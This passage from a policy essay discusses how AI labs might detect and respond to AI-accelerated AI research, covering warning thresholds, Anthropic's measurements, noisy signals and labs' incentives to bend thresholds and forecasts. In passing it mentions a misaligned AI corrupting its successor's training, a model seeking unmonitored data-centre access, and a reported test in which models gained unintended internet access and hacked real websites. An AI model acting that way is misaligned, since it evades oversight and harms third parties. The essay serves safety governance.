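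IFP gives governments similar advice. It favours measures that have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive. It also wants to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Better security against theft meets both conditions for a lab. It protects ordinary trade secrets if takeoff is slow and the lab's lead if takeoff is fast. A lab should do this kind of work first, because it can do so without knowing how fast takeoff will be. Before deciding on a long pause, which helps at one speed and hurts at another, the lab has to estimate how likely each speed is.

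### Davidson's plan for warning signs

In the 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson proposed that labs watch for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and pause if the signs appeared before certain protections were ready. Labs would measure:

- how fast their software was improving, so that they could predict the effect of the next model
- how well each new model did on difficult tasks that closely resembled real AI research
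- how much each model raised the productivity of their staff, using surveys and randomised trials

A lab would treat it as a warning if AI doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth of progress at the 2020–2023 rate took less than 18 months, or if a model could complete a wide range of hard research tasks by itself. The first test is meant to catch a gradual acceleration, which Davidson expected. Davidson included the second in case one new model took a lab from very little acceleration to a dangerous amount. If the evidence was unclear, the lab would give the model to a small fraction of its staff and measure the effect on their work.

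The protections are demanding. A respected outside body would have to approve the lab's highest-stakes decisions, and the lab's security would have to withstand a hostile government. The lab would need ways to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successor's training, such as cutting off the AI's internet access and having people check its output. It would also promise to use its AI workers to reduce risks, and it would state publicly how fast it thought it could safely go. Davidson didn't think any lab was ready for progress ten times as fast.

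This plan seems to conflict with the example above, in which the lab should carry on if takeoff is fast, but Davidson was advising all labs. If they all stopped at the same signs, no careless rival would overtake them. Outside approval has the same purpose, because Anthropic would worry less about OpenAI surging ahead if OpenAI also needed permission. A lab whose rivals have promised nothing is in a harder position, since a firm promise to pause could take effect at the worst time. Such a lab should finish its protections early, so that a warning doesn't force it into a long pause.

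In IFP's version of the plan, governments would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. IFP hopes concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about takeoff speed to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed up much should expect the threshold to burden companies very little. Limiting AI research to nine-month-old models is appealing partly for the same reason.

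### What do labs measure now?

Anthropic publishes some evidence on all three of Davidson's measurements. Its threshold for acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, is nearly the same as Davidson's. In August 2026 it judged that it had not reached that threshold, but SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident than before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that a doubling would be an early warning. The company is worried about a far larger acceleration, equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

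Anthropic tests research ability with CoBench, in which a model must find the root causes of problems the company has already solved. An internal model called Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was keeping the model to itself but not slowing development broadly.

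Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 employees and examined how staff used its coding tool. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a more recent Anthropic estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%.

Public evidence from other labs is patchier. OpenAI and Google have reported the length of tasks their models can handle in internal work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code. That shows how widely Google's staff use AI, but not how much AI speeds up the company's research. The AI Futures Project notes that many companies have begun giving METR confidential information that helps it assess risk.

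Davidson's first warning sign may already have appeared at Anthropic. METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, mostly due to AI, is uncertain and uses a later baseline than Davidson's. But it is close enough to the warning sign that a lab following the 2023 plan should already have its protections in place.

Anthropic didn't have all of Davidson's protections in August. Mowshowitz points out that its security precautions did not cover attacks by governments. The company has its own list of protections to complete by the time it reaches its threshold, including much stronger security and a system for logging and analysing all critical AI development. Mowshowitz thinks it is not close to finishing them, and that they would be inadequate anyway because they don't address loss of control or the concentration of power. The list also omits outside approval and a stated speed limit,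 both of which Davidson includes. Anthropic later delayed training by six weeks and moved staff to security and monitoring, which was part of what Davidson had in mind.

### Noisy signals and tests that wear out

The release of Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell whether progress has crossed a threshold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast. The threshold is a doubling, so the lower estimate falls just short of it and the higher one is more than twice as large. Even a large jump might not count, because the threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic believed that AI had not caused this one.

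Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead, but on CoBench it scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey revealed little about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and the report had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

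People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its true productivity gain is somewhat lower than its own figure, because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate such gains. Even a real gain in one kind of work may not speed up the whole lab much. If AI makes half the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the lab gets only 1.6 times as much done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

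Once models pass nearly every task in a test of research ability, the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. When Anthropic built CoBench, it left out tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which should keep the test informative for longer. But two more gains as large as Model 2's over Mythos 5 would take the score past 85%.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, since each has different weaknesses. They would be especially worried if a lab used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more faults in AI's work. They also want labs to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Davidson's warning signs don't distinguish between the two, but a lab has much more reason to slow down if its capability research alone has doubled in speed than if its safety research has too.

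### Signs that come too late

Davidson's measure of software progress would catch a gradual acceleration in time, but not an abrupt one. If progress suddenly became ten times as fast, three years' worth would take 3.6 months, and the lab would get its warning only after that progress had happened. A lab could watch for a smaller amount of progress, but then a single unusually good model might trigger the warning. This is why Davidson also wanted tests of each new model, which a lab can run before its staff start using it.

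Published reports are slower still. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. In a nine-month takeoff, outsiders might see one or two such reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that nobody has real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains. It recommends that labs continuously track measures such as the share of their code and experiments that AI agents produce.

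People may also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees the automated coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. This is one reason it wants to test moderate limits now.

Some triggers can work at any takeoff speed because specific events set them off. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs prepare for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. One person would have the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaved. A lab in a fast takeoff could then act within hours, without waiting for months of data.

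But an emergency plan only helps if the lab notices the emergency. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### Who decides whether a threshold counts?

Labs are under the most pressure to change a threshold when they are about to cross it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already weakened their promises to pause, and Anthropic's August report reworded some of its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on automated research acceptable, but objects that the biological weapons threshold now covers only one route to danger.

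Mowshowitz expects labs to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to be cautious with an obviously risky model even if it hasn't crossed one. That may lead to good decisions for now. But he wants labs to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will usually find a reason to exempt it. A lab should be able to relax a rule if it has good evidence, but it should require the strongest evidence when a decision is pending. For example, it could apply looser thresholds only to models it hasn't started training.

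Forecasts are even easier to adjust than thresholds. In the example at the start of this section, a lab that wants to race can justify it by raising its estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 60% to 70%, which is well within the range of honest disagreement, or by deciding that its rival is more careless than it looks. Davidson points out that labs can roughly track each other's chips but can hardly see each other's software progress, which makes it easy for a lab to suspect whatever suits its plans.

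A lab can use either a slow or a fast forecast to justify racing. Its leaders can say that a slow takeoff will give them time to fix mistakes, or that a fast one means they must not let a careless rival win. A useful question for them is therefore which forecast would make them slow down. If they can't name one, their decision probably doesn't depend on their beliefs about takeoff speed.

Anthropic argues that a lab that paused alone would only change who leads. In the worked example, that is roughly true in a fast takeoff and false in a gradual one. Anthropic may well be right about its own position, but the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI. Its August report concluded that the benefits of continuing this work outweigh the downsides. Mowshowitz, who sees merit on both sides, says the company obviously can't be objective about this.

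Outside forecasts can help if the lab chooses the forecasters before it knows their answers. It could agree to use the average of several groups that disagree, such as the AI Futures Project and sceptics like Erdil. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, so averaging his estimate with one other would give at most 60%, even if the other forecaster was certain it would happen. Two forecasters are too few to rely on, but a fixed list would prevent the lab from switching to whichever one supported its plans.

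The AI Futures Project would do something similar for its limit on risk, averaging the outside assessors' estimates with the same weights for every company. Companies would still pressure the assessors, but they would at least have to argue their case to people who don't profit from the answer.

A lab can also publish its reasoning in advance, including how likely a fast takeoff would have to be before it ruled out a pause, how careless it believes its rivals are, and what evidence would change its mind. Outsiders could then check whether its forecasts changed because of new evidence or because it had a new model to release.
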